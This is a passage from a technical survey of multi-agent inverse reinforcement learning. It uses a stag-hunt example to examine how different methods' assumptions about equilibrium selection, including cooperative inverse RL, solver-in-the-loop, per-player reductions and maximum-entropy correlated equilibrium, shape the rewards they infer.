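The assumption is sound when one controller runs all the players, as with signals run by one program or several robots run by one planner. It is also sound when the players have a common reward and reliably coordinate on the best joint action. A common reward does not guarantee this coordination. Suppose the hunters pool their catch and split it evenly. Each then gets 2 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0.5 otherwise. Their rewards are identical, but a hunter who switches alone from (hare, hare) drops from 1 to 0.5, so the pair can stay there.

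An analyst should therefore ask how the players could have left a poor equilibrium, which the record of hares doesn't show. Hunters who can talk before each hunt can agree to leave it, but hunters who choose without seeing each other may not be able to.

### A human and a robot as one coordinator

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same assumption in a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows which of several possible reward functions, labeled θ, is the true one. The robot learns θ by watching the human, who has reason to act informatively because the robot's later actions will serve the human too.

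They prove that this two-player problem reduces to a problem with one decision-maker. In the reduced problem, a coordinator sees everything both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "go left if θ is 1 and right if θ is 2", which the human applies to the true θ. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The coordinator has to track only the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ. With 100 world states and 8 possible values of θ, the reduced problem has 800 hidden states.

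Most of the computation comes from the number of possible rules for the human, each of which assigns an action to every possible reward. A human with 4 actions and 8 possible rewards has 4⁸, or 65,536, such rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth in computation with a method that also works for humans who are not fully rational.

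An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the optimal pair of policies differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human acting alone would make two staples. A robot that sees this infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first step and gains 4.1 on the second.

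Treating the players as one team works only if the human and robot agree on what an action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the reward parameters θ, and they leave the case of several optimal pairs for future work. They call programming both players with a set policy "clearly infeasible in reality". Assuming a coordinator is a selection assumption about how the robot should interpret the human's actions.

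### Misreading a human who may or may not be teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal human pursues the reward, and a pedagogic human chooses actions that teach it. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic. Suppose a robot is unsure whether it may walk on the grass and sees a person take the pavement. A literal person takes the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed, so with even prior odds, the literal robot concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the pedagogic robot becomes almost certain that it is forbidden.

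Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a common payoff the four possible pairs rank in the same order, from best to worst, though neighbors in the ranking may tie:

| Human | Robot | Why the pair does at least as well as the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is the best reply to a pedagogic human |
| Pedagogic | Literal | By definition, teaching a literal robot pays at least as well as ignoring it |
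| Literal | Literal | This robot is the best reply to a literal human |
| Literal | Pedagogic | (last) |

So a robot that wrongly presumes teaching does worse than one that wrongly presumes none, or at best equally well.

They then checked this on data from 60 people who moved through grids where each of three tile colors was either safe or lost them points. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned what a learner would score after watching them. The robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was true. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one.

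Variation among people in the teaching group explains part of the result. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

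Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help it infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that this is possible using an example with nine observations. One model makes the observed behavior four times as probable as the other model does, but gives the true hidden causes a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model. The published proof has an exponent one too high in the second figure, which would reverse the comparison. This result matters for any method that validates a selection assumption by how well it predicts play.

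### Inferring how much each player cares about the others

A team player cares about everyone's reward equally, and a selfish one only about their own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer where each player lies. In a group of *n* players, player *i* has a private reward *r*ᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ, and acts on

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i} r_k .$$

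A two-player model can give each player an objective equal to their own reward plus λ times the other's. If λ is 1 for both players, the game is fully cooperative. If λ is 0, each player is self-interested, and if it is −1, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers can then estimate λ instead of assuming that the players act as a team.

Watching one group is usually not enough to tell whether a player helps a partner out of kindness or because helping is privately rewarding. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each player appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the data determine λ exactly and the private rewards up to a constant. Changing the partner changes the part of a player's reward that comes from caring about the partner, but not the private reward. The theorem assumes that players are in a quantal response equilibrium, with β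 known, and that they know one another's private rewards.

On random games with three players and 512 states, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024, where random guessing scores 1. When restricted to one group, the same method had an error of 0.352. They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly antisocial cooks who worked in pairs, and used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. A competing method that did not use several groups produced a partner that was no more helpful, and sometimes less helpful, when set to be more altruistic.

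Altruism does not, however, explain why the hunters always choose hare. If one hunter switches to stag while the other keeps choosing hare, the first loses 1 and the second still gets 1. So (hare, hare) is an equilibrium at every λ, and we cannot infer from the always-hare record how much the hunters care about each other.

Equilibrium selection is also a problem in one of the two methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis propose. That method computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate reward and scores the data against it. They state that this equilibrium is unique, but the stag hunt at β = 3 has three, including one in which each hunter chooses *stag* with probability 0.929. If the solver returns that one for the true payoffs, both hunters choose *hare* in only 0.5% of hunts, compared with 86.3% in the noisy record. Their other method, which performs better, avoids this problem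 by estimating the strategies from the data and measuring how far each one is from the logistic reply to the others. For the noisy hunters, that distance is zero under the true payoffs.

### Teammates who must guess each other's goals

People who have just met can't play as one controller, because they don't yet know what the others want. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, account for this uncertainty in their method, MIRL-ToM. The analyst supplies a list of possible goal profiles. At each step, the method uses a teammate's actions so far to update the probability that a player would assign to each of the teammate's possible profiles. It then infers each player's reward separately, as in a single-agent problem, simulating the teammate from those changing beliefs.

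Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search and rescue in which a medic and an explorer must evacuate victims together. They recorded 16 runs and compared four sets of profiles. When the analyst's only profile gave the teammate the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights never converged. With reasonable profiles, the inferred rewards reproduced the behavior well, including for teammates who were themselves learning about each other. The inferred weights were less accurate. Even with a perfect model of the explorer, the analyst inferred that the medic's weight on evacuating victims was between 0.25 and 0.28, when the true weight was 0.63.

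This approach replaces the assumption about the pair with one about each player's beliefs. If the analyst assumes each hunter believes the other will hunt hare, the always-hare record implies only the Nash inequality, which the true payoffs satisfy. If every profile on the list has each hunter expecting the other to hunt stag, the record implies that hare is better than a shared stag, which again rules out the true payoffs.

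### Team values built from individual ones

Recent cooperative methods keep the common reward but avoid computing with joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. They use a technique from QMIX, a reinforcement learning method. As *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, QMIX gives each agent its own value function and combines them into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises. Each agent can then choose the action it values most, and together these actions maximize the team value.

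*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) applies this to demonstrations. Each agent's value function implies a reward for that agent. One network combines these rewards, and another combines the values of states. Both networks must be convex and non-decreasing, which keeps the training problem convex. The method imitated demonstrators better than rival methods did in several environments, including a version of the StarCraft video game. *MisoDICE* (2025), which learns from unlabeled demonstrations of mixed quality, combines the state values linearly because networks with more layers make its training problem non-convex.

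The restriction that makes these methods tractable also prevents them from representing the team reward in the stag hunt. Suppose a non-decreasing network combines one number per hunter and action into the team's total reward. If hunter 1's number for stag is at least as high as the one for hare, then when the other hunter chooses hare, the network must give stag at least as high a total as hare, but the true totals are 1 and 2. If the number for hare is higher, then when the other hunter chooses stag, the network must give hare at least as high a total as stag, but the true totals are 1 and 4. Bui and colleagues' reward network has this form, so it can't represent the true team reward in the one-shot game, whatever the record contains. This hardly matters for copying the hunters, since a high number for hare reproduces their behavior.

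In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi drop the central controller. They model a human and a robot as separate decision-makers in a decentralized Markov decision process, so that the robot can learn from demonstrations and then work with a human on the same task. The two still share one reward, and as in the example of the pooled hunters above, an analyst can't tell from a shared reward alone which equilibrium a pair will reach.

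## Computing a Nash equilibrium inside the learning loop

Self-interested hunters have no controller, so an analyst who wants to predict their play from their payoffs has to compute an equilibrium. The standard multi-agent method, as Fu and colleagues describe it, alternates between solving a game and learning rewards. The analyst guesses the rewards, and a solver finds an equilibrium of the resulting game, usually a Nash equilibrium. The analyst then adjusts the rewards to bring this equilibrium closer to the recorded play, and repeats the process. The solver returns only one equilibrium even if the game has several, so whatever determines which one it returns is the selection assumption.

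### A loop that infers other drivers' goals

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, built such a loop for a robot or car that doesn't know where the others are heading. Each player has a cost function with unknown parameters θ, such as a goal position or a preferred speed. They first pose the inference as a joint search for the parameters θ and trajectories *X* that best explain the recorded positions *Y*:

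$$\max_{\theta,\,X}\; p(Y\mid X)\quad\text{subject to } X \text{ being an equilibrium of the game with parameters } \theta.$$

This is hard to compute, so they use a solver to find one equilibrium *X*\*(θ) for each θ and maximize *p*(*Y* | *X*\*(θ)) over θ alone.

If every θ has exactly one equilibrium, the two problems are the same. Otherwise, this substitution introduces the selection assumption. In the first problem, the analyst may pair the parameters with whichever equilibrium fits the data, so the true stag hunt payoffs explain the always-hare record perfectly when paired with (hare, hare). In the second, the true payoffs explain that record only if the solver returns (hare, hare).

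To adjust θ, the loop needs to know how the equilibrium moves when θ changes. Liu and colleagues write all the players' optimality conditions as one system of equations, *F*(*z*, θ) = 0, where *z* holds the trajectories and the multipliers on the constraints. Differentiating the system gives

$$\frac{dz}{d\theta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

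for the variables that lie strictly inside their limits. A variable at a limit normally stays there under a small change in θ, so its derivative is zero.

In 100 simulated trials of merging onto a road with seven vehicles, the planner had one collision. An earlier inverse-game method that left out constraints such as collision avoidance during inference had seven, and a planner that assumed constant velocities had 43. But the same solver software also computed the equilibrium that the simulated drivers played, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when real drivers settle on an equilibrium that the solver would not return.

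### Where the solver's choice comes from

Many solvers improve an initial guess until no player can gain by deviating alone, so the guess can determine which equilibrium they reach. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) starts every solve from the trajectories the agents would follow if they applied no control. If two cars approach a narrow gap and either could go first, this guess may determine which one does before the analyst has considered either car's goals.

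Suppose again that the analyst knows every payoff in the hunters' game except the value *x* of a shared stag. The solver starts with each hunter choosing stag with probability *p* and moves both toward the animal with the higher expected payoff. At the start, stag is worth *px* and hare is worth 1, so the solver returns (stag, stag) if *px* is above 1 and (hare, hare) if it is below. The always-hare record therefore implies that *x* is less than 1/*p*, a limit that depends only on the solver's starting point. The limit is 1.11 for *p* = 0.9, 2 for *p* = 0.5, and 10 for *p* = 0.1.

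Some loops save time by starting each solve from the previous solution, so the predicted equilibrium also depends on the order in which the loop tries rewards. If *x* rises from 0.5 to 2, the solver starts at (hare, hare) and stays there. If *x* falls from 3 to 2, it can start at (stag, stag) and stay there, so the same payoffs give two different predictions.

If a solver checks the joint actions in order and returns the first equilibrium it finds, the result depends on how the analyst ordered the actions. In a stag hunt, it returns (stag, stag) if stag is listed first and (hare, hare) if hare is.

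Other solvers search all the equilibria for the one that maximizes an objective. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) do this explicitly in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, where they design payoffs that lead players to a desired outcome. This requires much the same loop as inferring payoffs from an observed outcome. They point out that existing gradient methods assume a unique Nash equilibrium, and that parts of the set of Nash equilibria can appear or vanish as the payoffs change. They instead use correlated equilibria, allow a small tolerance in the no-gain condition, and select the equilibrium with the highest entropy. This equilibrium is always unique and changes continuously with the payoffs, so the loop can follow a gradient almost everywhere. That solves the computational problem, but an analyst who used the method to infer rewards would still be assuming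 that the players had chosen the most random equilibrium.

### The hunters in the loop

Now suppose the solver returns (stag, stag) whenever that is an equilibrium. For any *x* above 1, including the true value of 2, it predicts stag, so the always-hare record has probability zero. Below 1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag does better by switching to hare. (stag, stag) is then no longer an equilibrium, the solver returns (hare, hare), and the probability of the record jumps to one. The loop can therefore fit the data only with a value of *x* below 1, which leads the analyst to conclude wrongly that a shared stag is worth less than a hare.

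The record doesn't determine how far below 1 the estimate goes. A search that starts at 2 and lowers *x* in steps of 0.3 stops at 0.8, while one that starts at −5 stays there. A gradient search that starts at 2 never moves, because both hunters' probabilities are at their limits at (stag, stag) and the derivative is zero. The loop is much better suited to driving than to the stag hunt, because cars' trajectories usually vary smoothly with their goals. But an otherwise smooth fit can still jump when the equilibrium that the solver was following disappears.

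A solver that returns the mixed equilibrium fails in the opposite direction. In that equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 1/*x*, because that leaves the partner indifferent between stag and hare. The predicted probability of choosing stag therefore falls as the stag's value, *x*, rises. If the hunters in the record always chose hare, the loop can keep improving its fit by raising *x* without limit.

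Both loops return rewards that predict the record well, so we can't detect the error from the quality of the fit. Fu and colleagues note that it is hard even to tell whether we have found a correct solution unless we enumerate all the equilibria a reward allows.

### Using the recorded play in place of a solver

Checking whether a known joint strategy is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, because it only requires testing whether any player could gain by deviating while the others keep to their recorded strategies. Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, use this to solve for each agent's reward separately. They assume that the analyst knows the agents' policies and that these form a Nash equilibrium.

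Lin and colleagues restate the method as a linear program. With *B*_π and *D*_π as in the team condition of the previous section, and *B*_{π|a₁} for the case where player 1 switches to *a*₁ while player 2 keeps to the record, player 1's program is

$$\max_{r_1}\; \sum_s \min_{a_1}\big[(B_\pi-B_{\pi\mid a_1})D_\pi r_1\big](s)-\kappa\lVert r_1\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (B_\pi-B_{\pi\mid a_1})D_\pi r_1\ge 0 .$$

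The constraint is the Nash condition, and the objective favors a wide margin over the best alternative, as in Ng and Russell's single-agent program. The penalty, weighted by κ, encourages rewards with few nonzero entries. The minimum must exclude actions the player uses, because their margin is always zero.

This program handles the always-hare record but not the noisy one. The noisy hunters use both actions, and in an exact Nash equilibrium those actions must have equal value, so there is no margin to maximize. Only the penalty then affects the solution, and the program returns zero for every payoff.

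### Assuming a particular equilibrium without a solver

A per-player program says only that the observed play is *an* equilibrium. Lin and colleagues add assumptions about which one it is. They think the analyst must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions cannot reveal it. Besides the team problem, they pose four problems for self-interested players:

| Assumed equilibrium | Condition beyond equilibrium | How the method picks a reward |
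|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | No player loses when the other deviates | Closest to a Gaussian prior |
| Coordination | No outcome gives any player more | Closest to a Gaussian prior |
| Utilitarian correlated | Largest total value of any correlated equilibrium | Linear program |
| Utilitarian Nash | Largest total value of any Nash equilibrium | Linear program |

Their example of an adversarial equilibrium is two power suppliers competing in a local market, but the concept also fits the hunters at (hare, hare). A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the partner does, so the partner's deviation can't hurt. The true payoffs satisfy all the adversarial conditions at (hare, hare) but violate the coordination conditions. The adversarial conditions don't include the payoff for a shared stag, so the prior alone determines the estimate of *x*.

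For the adversarial and coordination problems, Lin and colleagues rely on uniqueness. They say that a game has at most one adversarial equilibrium and at most one coordination equilibrium, so the observed play has probability one under rewards that make it that equilibrium and zero otherwise. But only the equilibrium payoffs are unique, and several joint actions can give them. With the payoffs that the coordination method infers for the hunters, 1.5 for either shared catch, both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are coordination equilibria, so the payoffs don't predict which pair of actions the hunters choose.

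The two utilitarian problems are harder because there is no known set of linear conditions on the rewards that makes the observed play the *best* equilibrium. The linear program therefore requires only that it be an equilibrium and leaves the rest to the objective. Let *V*(*s*) be the players' total value from state *s* under the observed play, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) player *i*'s value if they take the joint action *a* once and then return to the observed play. The program is

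$$\max\;\sum_s\Big[V(s)-\mu\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big]-\kappa\big(\lVert r_1\rVert_1+\lVert r_2\rVert_1\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)\le y(s),\qquad V(s)\le y(s),$$

together with the correlated or Nash inequalities. At the optimum, *y*(*s*) is the largest total the pair could get by changing their joint action once. The term with weight μ penalizes the shortfall from this total. A program that minimized the shortfall alone could return all zeros, so the objective also includes *V*(*s*), which favors large rewards. The last term, with weight κ, is one of the penalties Lin and colleagues suggest adding.

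With the other payoffs known, (hare, hare) gives a total of 2, and the best total is the larger of 2 and 2*x*. The true value, *x* = 2, gets a penalty of 2μ for the shortfall, while any *x* up to 1 gets none. Without a further penalty on the size of the rewards, all values up to 1 are therefore equally good and rank above the true one. With that penalty, the program returns *x* = 0, which makes stag worthless.

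The objective can also mislead when the assumption is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and therefore the best one. But the program still penalizes the true payoffs because mutual defection yields less than cooperation, so it favors payoffs without a dilemma. The theorem that Lin and colleagues offer in support of the objective compares different equilibria of the same game, whereas the program compares different games with the same observed play. Their method did recover rewards accurately in grid games, which they attribute partly to strong prior information and tuned penalties.

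### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues' method, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR), works with any suitable single-agent algorithm. In a Markov game, it first estimates each player's policy from the record. It then holds the other players to their estimated policies, which leaves player *i* with an ordinary decision problem:

$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s),\qquad R^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}\big[R_i(s,a)\big].$$

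A single-agent inverse method infers a reward for this induced decision problem, and the procedure repeats for each player.

The guarantee depends on a property called utility matching. A pair of algorithms, one inferring rewards and the other optimizing them, has this property to within ε if every policy that is optimal for the inferred reward earns within ε of the demonstrator under every reward in the class considered. This rules out inferring the zero reward, for which every policy is optimal. The paper's first theorem states that if utility matching holds in every player's induced problem, the observed play is an ε-equilibrium of the inferred rewards. When the other players keep to their observed play, a policy that is optimal for player *i*'s inferred reward earns within ε of the demonstrator under every reward in the class, including the inferred one, so player *i* can gain at most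 ε by deviating. The theorem doesn't require a unique equilibrium.

A second theorem bounds the Nash gap of the learned strategies under the *true* rewards. In a one-shot game with *N* players and a broad enough class of rewards, this gap is at most 2*N*ε + δ, where δ is the demonstrators' Nash gap. The theorem doesn't cover Markov games in general, because one player's change of policy can alter the states the others face.

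Utility matching is harder to satisfy when players mix their actions. If an ordinary optimizer faces the noisy hunters, every reward makes either one animal uniquely best or both equally good. The optimizer matches the record most closely by hunting hare every time, which differs from the record in 7.1% of choices. If the class includes rewards where the two animals' values differ by 1, ε is at least 0.071, and the second theorem allows an additional Nash gap of up to 0.28.

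A reward inferred this way depends only on the player's own action, so in a one-shot game it reveals one row of the payoff matrix (or a mixture of rows). Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for the same intersection. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and each driver gets −10 in a crash. The demonstrators are in the equilibrium where driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. IESAR gives driver 2 a reward of 0.267 for going straight, whether or not driver 1 swerves, so driver 2's inferred payoff is the same for crashing as for winning. The learned behavior has no regret, but the other pure equilibrium, where the roles are reversed, is no longer an equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

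Choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set can create equilibria that the true game lacks. The utility-matching reward has the reverse problem. In a one-shot game with a pure equilibrium, it makes each player's recorded action best whatever the others do, so the recorded play becomes the only equilibrium and any other equilibria of the true game are lost. This does no harm if the analyst uses the reward only against the recorded opponents, which is the case the guarantees cover.

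In Markov games, errors in the estimated policies can also increase the utility-matching error. If each estimate is within *c* of the true policy in every state, the increase is at most 2*r*_max*Nc*/(1−γ)², where *r*_max is the largest reward, *N* is the number of players and γ is the discount factor. With two players, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.01, this bound is 4, while the total discounted reward is at most 10.

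IESAR did better in practice than this bound suggests. In Keep-Away, a game where an adversary tries to push an agent away from a landmark, its learned policies had an estimated Nash gap of 0.067, compared with 0.033 for a competing method that runs a solver inside its learning loop and 41 for random policies. Fu and colleagues consider the first two roughly equivalent. However, the agent earned −6.5 under IESAR's policies and −3.8 under the demonstrators' policies, even though both pairs of policies had small gaps. IESAR may have found a different near-equilibrium, although the estimated gap also depends on how well the optimizer searched for deviations.

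Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a logistic follower replies. They prove that in some of these games, no number of replies to a single leader strategy is enough to guarantee that the leader will choose well afterwards. The noisy hunters illustrate the problem. Hunter 2's choices at β = 3 fit the true payoffs, but they fit equally well if a stag is worth 0.142 to hunter 2 whether or not hunter 1 helps. If hunter 1 always hunted stag, hunter 2 would join in 95% of the time under the true payoffs but only 7% under the alternative. An analyst who chose the alternative would advise hunter 1 to stay with hare, forgoing about 0.9 per hunt. Bergerault and colleagues solve this by letting the learner vary the leader's strategy, which an analyst with only a record of past play cannot do.

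*MA-UITD* (2026) scores a reward by whether that reward makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given an explicit belief about what the other players will do. Equilibrium affects the score only through this belief.

### A contest between rewards and deviations

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, treat all the players at once, again without computing an equilibrium. Write the payoffs as *u*ᵢ(*x*; θ), where θ is unknown, and let *x*† be the observed strategies. Their theorem states that the parameters under which *x*† is a Nash equilibrium are exactly the solutions of

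$$\min_{\theta}\max_{y}\;\sum_i\Big[u_i(y_i,x^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x^\dagger;\theta)\Big].$$

One side picks the payoff parameters θ and the other picks a deviation *y*ᵢ for each player. The sum is the players' total gain if each deviated separately while the others kept to the observed play *x*†. If some θ makes *x*† an equilibrium, the smallest value of the maximized sum is zero. The algorithm updates θ to lower the sum and *y* to raise it, then averages the values of θ it visited.

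The method requires the analyst to know the form of the payoffs up to θ and to be able to compute their values and gradients. The polynomial-time guarantee also requires each player's gain from deviating to be a convex function of θ. For one-shot games that meet these requirements and a few smoothness conditions, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. For Markov games, the analyst needs a differentiable simulator of the game, and the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion at ε = 0.1 before constants.

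Goktas and colleagues aim to recover any parameters that make the observed play an equilibrium, and acknowledge that the true parameters generally can't be recovered. Under the Nash assumption, every value of *x* is consistent with the always-hare record, so the algorithm returns the value it started with.

They also treat the case where the analyst sees only samples of play or some consequence of it, such as market prices. They search for the payoffs and an equilibrium together, penalizing both the mismatch with the data and the gain from deviating. The data therefore help determine which equilibrium they find, as in the joint search that Liu and colleagues posed before they substituted a solver. But the problem now includes finding an equilibrium, and the algorithm guarantees only a local solution.

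### The same record under each assumption

All of these methods can fit the always-hare record, but they lead to different conclusions about the value *x* of a shared stag. The table is for an analyst who knows the other payoffs.

| Method | What it presumes about the observed play | Inferred *x* (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver that returns (stag, stag) if it can | It is the equilibrium the solver would return | Below 1 |
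| Solver that returns the mixed equilibrium if it can | It is the equilibrium the solver would return | Rises without limit from a start above 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, coordination | No outcome is better for either player | At most 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, utilitarian programs | It is the best equilibrium | At most 1 (0 with the size penalty) |
| Lin and colleagues, adversarial | It is an equilibrium in which deviations don't hurt the other player | The prior's value |
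| Reddy and colleagues | It is an equilibrium | Any value (0 with the size penalty) |
| IESAR | It is an equilibrium | No estimate |
| Goktas and colleagues | It is an equilibrium | The starting value |

A prior, a penalty or a starting value can determine the result even when the method assumes nothing about which equilibrium the players chose. Such methods can still return the true value, whereas those in the first four rows exclude it or rank it below a false one.

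Methods without a solver instead require the analyst to know how the players behave. Liu and colleagues point out that related methods in control engineering, which split the game into one problem per player, need complete trajectories without noise. When the analyst sees only some positions, or sees them inaccurately, a solver can fill in the rest. The analyst can then run the solver from several starting points for each candidate reward and keep the equilibrium that fits best, which approximates the original joint search. For the hunters, a starting point near (hare, hare) makes the record fit perfectly at every *x*. The analyst therefore no longer concludes that stag is poor prey, but still cannot estimate its value.

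## Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

An analyst who doesn't know which equilibrium the players reached can also spread probability over the possible outcomes instead of relying on the equilibrium a solver picks. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) do this with correlated equilibria in *Computational Rationalization*. They find the predictions consistent with a short record of joint play and choose the one with the highest entropy. This also gives estimates of the players' reward weights.

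### Which predictions the record allows

Each player's payoff is a weighted sum of features, *u*ᵢ(*a*) = θᵢ(*a*)·*w*. The analyst knows the features θᵢ(*a*) of every joint action *a* but not the weights *w*, which all players share. Two features are enough for the hunters: whether the hunter catches a hare (true weight 1) and whether the hunter shares a stag (true weight 2).

Now imagine that a signal tells each player what to do, and that player *i* considers a switch *f*: whenever the signal says *x*, do *y* instead. If σ is the distribution over joint actions, the switch changes the player's average features by

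$$r_f(\sigma)=\sum_{a:\,a_i=x}\sigma(a)\,\big[\theta_i(y,a_{-i})-\theta_i(a)\big],$$

and so changes the average payoff by *r*_f(σ)·*w*. The regret *R*(σ, *w*) is the largest such gain over all players and switches. If no switch brings a gain, σ is a correlated equilibrium for the weights *w*.

The analyst can't compute the regret under the true weights. Waugh and colleagues therefore require the prediction σ̂ to have no more regret than the recorded play σ̃ under *any* weights, a condition they call strong rationality:

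$$R(\hat\sigma,w)\le R(\tilde\sigma,w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

If this failed for some *w*, players with those weights would gain more by deviating from the predicted play than from their actual play.

The condition looks hard to use, because it covers infinitely many weights and multiplies each by the unknown σ̂. But it holds exactly when every regret vector of the prediction is a weighted average of the regret vectors in the record:

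$$r_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g \eta_{fg}\,r_g(\tilde\sigma),\qquad \eta_{fg}\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\eta_{fg}=1.$$

If some regret vector *r*_f(σ̂) lay outside the set of weighted averages of the recorded play's regret vectors, the prediction σ̂ would have more regret than the recorded play under some utility weights *w*. The equations requiring each *r*_f(σ̂) to be such an average are linear in σ̂ and the averaging weights η, so the allowed predictions form a convex set with flat sides, the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. The recorded play always belongs to it, even if the players were only roughly in equilibrium.

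In the always-hare record, a hunter who switched from hare to stag would lose one hare and gain no stag, so the vector for that switch is (−1, 0). The switch from stag to hare never comes up, so its vector is (0, 0). Every average of the two has a zero in the stag entry. A prediction in which one hunter sometimes hunts stag while the other hunts hare would make that entry positive, and one in which both sometimes hunt stag would make it negative. The always-hare record therefore allows no prediction but itself, and the same is true of the noisy record.

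The result is very different if the analyst already knows the payoff table up to scale and uses a hunter's true payoff as the only feature. The polytope then contains every correlated equilibrium of the stag hunt, including the one where both hunt stag every morning, even if the hunters were observed hunting hare for a thousand mornings. Oddly, knowing more about the payoffs makes the prediction less precise, because the method uses the observed play only through its regret. Always hunting stag and always hunting hare both have zero regret, although stag gives twice the payoff.

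### What the entropy rule guarantees

When several predictions remain, Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ σ̂(*a*) log σ̂(*a*), which is always unique. It also minimizes the worst-case log-loss, −Σ σ(*a*) log σ̂(*a*), over all possible true behaviors σ in the polytope.

For the hunters with known payoffs, the rule selects uniform play, with probability 1/4 on each of the four outcomes. This is the hunters' coin-toss equilibrium, and no distribution over four outcomes has higher entropy. Its log-loss is log 4, about 1.39, whatever the hunters do. A prediction that put probability 1 on both hunting stag would have zero log-loss if they did so and infinite log-loss if they hunted hare.

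This protects the analyst, but it gives no reason to think that players choose the most random equilibrium, and hunters who have settled on hare plainly haven't. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007) studied the concept for games with known payoffs in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*. They suggested that players may choose this equilibrium because they want to be hard to predict, and they hoped that simple learning rules might lead to it. But in their preliminary experiments, players who learned by reducing their regret did not seem to converge to any specific correlated equilibrium, let alone the maximum-entropy one.

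### Presuming that the hunters played it

Suppose an analyst took the entropy rule as a description of the hunters and looked for the value *x* of a shared stag that best explains their play. With a hare worth 1 and a lone stag hunter getting 0, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium changes with *x* as follows:

| Value of a shared stag | Both hare | One of each | Both stag |
|---|---|---|---|
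| Below 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 (true) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 7 | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| 18 | 54% | 6% | 40% |

As long as a shared stag is worth more than a hare, the equilibrium never gives the hare pair a probability much above 54%. To explain hunters who always choose hare, the analyst has to set *x* below 1, which makes hare the better choice whatever the partner does. The noisy record rules out such values because it contains some stag hunting, and its best fit is an *x* of about 7. At that value, the equilibrium has both hunters choosing stag on a third of mornings, compared with 0.5% in the record. The estimate of *x* is therefore too low for the first record and far too high for the noisy one, although the same payoffs underlie both.

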